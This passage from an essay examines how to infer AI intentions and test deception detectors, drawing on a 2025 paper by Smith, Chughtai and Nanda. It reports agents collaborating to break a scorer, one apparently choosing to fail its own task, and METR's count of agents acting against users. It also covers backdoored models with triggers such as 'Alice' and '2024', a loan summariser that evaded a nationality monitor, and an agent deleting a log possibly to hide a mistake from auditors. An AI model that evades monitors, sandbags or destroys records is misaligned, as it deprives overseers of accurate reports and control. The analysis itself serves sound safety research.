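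Messages between agents working together are better evidence of a motive than an explanation requested afterwards. The agents used these messages to divide the work, and an agent that misdescribed its aim would have received the wrong kind of help. The messages are also the kind of evidence Bratman's account requires, because they show agents settling on a goal and working out the steps towards it.

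It is harder to say what each agent intended. Shivam reports that one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and that the agents who received them often passed on parts of the work. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An agent at the end of such a chain might do a small technical job without knowing what it was for, like someone who repairs the pump without knowing about the poison. Another agent wrote that it should obey the collective, hesitated, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task, so passing its test can't have been its reason.

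Investigators could test the rival explanations by giving some copies of the agents a full description of the scorer and others the solutions, then seeing which copies still tried to break in. According to The Decoder, METR has asked that outside experts be allowed to run the models involved, analyse their training data and find out whether the models would have gone further in other circumstances. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

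### Testing a deception detector

A deception detector is a method of telling when an AI system is trying to deceive someone, ideally before its behaviour reveals this. The usual proposal is a probe that sorts the system's activations into honest and deceptive ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers can't yet tell whether any such detector works. To test one, they need examples they already know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. But an example is deceptive in this sense only if the system is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so researchers have to know the system's beliefs and goals before they can test the detector meant to reveal them.

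One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs to relieve itself, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. The same question arises for a model that developers trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, or to write insecure code when it sees "2024".

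A less artificial example is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons or acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say someone would have to investigate.

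Role-play also makes intent harder to judge. In one benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was yes, but it also included a first-person description of ramrod posture and adrenaline in the veins. The benchmark's rules would label this answer dishonest, though it reads more like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such a prompt, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher.

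A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen. It was hard to talk out of this claim, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the benchmark's roles. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its answers were false but not dishonest, and an evaluator who compared them with what it says elsewhere would have wrongly labelled them dishonest.

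Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could use cases where the model writes down that it is going to deceive someone. These cases are usually clear, and current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. But a detector tested only on these cases might be detecting the written plan, and it could then miss a later model that planned without writing anything. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check whether the model actually believed it.

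Behaviour can sometimes settle what a system intends in a particular case. In one test, models had to answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter, after being told that the correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plans. The wrong letter alone looks like a deliberate trick, but a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it.

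### What internal evidence adds

Deception may not look the same inside a network each time. Smith and colleagues mention chess programs that search through possible moves. Such a program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, yet have no internal state that represents them. It plays each one because that move comes out best in the search. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a network's behavior without there being a single feature for a probe to find.

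Even then, activations can help in a particular case, such as that of the deleted log file. The developers might find one internal state that carries the information that the disk is full and another that carries the information that auditors will see the mistake. They could suppress each in turn and rerun the agent from just before the deletion. If the agent keeps the file when they suppress the disk state but still deletes it when they suppress the auditor state, it probably acted to free space. They could also suppress an unrelated state by the same amount to check whether the agent was just reacting to the disturbance.

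If either reason alone was enough to produce the deletion, suppressing one would change nothing, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the agent didn't have that reason. They would have to suppress both together, much as Ward and colleagues have to consider sets of outcomes. Self-repair in the network could similarly hide an effect.

Suppose they find that the state about the auditors caused the deletion. This meets the first part of Davidson's condition, but the deletion could still be a reflex. In training, the agent may have seen so many cases in which someone mentioned a mistake and then deleted a file that the mention of a mistake now leads directly to a deletion. The developers can check this by telling the agent that the auditors already have a copy of the record. If it was trying to keep them from finding out, it no longer has a reason to delete the file, whereas a reflex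 might well remain. Changing the circumstances in this way shows whether the effect they found by intervening depends on what deletion would achieve.

Internal evidence of what a system believes doesn't necessarily show what it intends. Even if Anthropic's tool correctly detected that Mythos 5 sometimes represented its target as real, this did not show what the model was trying to achieve.

### How much certainty practice requires

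A defender of internal knowledge can reply that nobody needs to establish an intention beyond all doubt. Courts and employers judge people's intentions without looking inside them, whereas developers can trace causes inside a network, run thousands of copies and change one circumstance at a time. If every test supports the same conclusion, demanding more seems excessive.

Smith and colleagues share much of this attitude. They adopt Dennett's view of belief and accept that some questions about what a system believes may have no answer. When someone says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. This rarely matters, because he would go home to look whichever of these he believed. Similarly, developers don't need an exact account of what an agent meant to hide, as long as they would restrict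 the agent under every reasonable account.

The reply is less convincing where several intentions fit the results of the tests people have run. Animals have fairly predictable needs, so a biologist can often infer what an animal believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and that changing the circumstances to test one may alter the other. This may have happened when GPT-4 refused its second translation. In conversation, a model can also do little except produce words, so there are few actions to compare with what it says. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, which act as well as talk, and they think strategic deception should in principle be identifiable in AI systems, as it is in intelligent animals.

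How strong the evidence must be also depends on how it will be used. A detector that often raises false alarms can still help choose which transcripts a person should read, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model that had done nothing visibly wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that even if a detector works on strategic deception, developers need to demonstrate that it does before they take such serious steps.

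Judging responsibility also requires choosing a concept of intention. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes side effects. A broader concept, indirect intent, includes results that the agent didn't want but regarded as almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends to kill the passengers. If the agent deleted the log to free space, knowing that the record of its mistake would be lost, it didn't directly intend to destroy the record but may have indirectly intended to. Its developers could not learn from more experiments on the agent which kind of intent a rule against destroying records requires.
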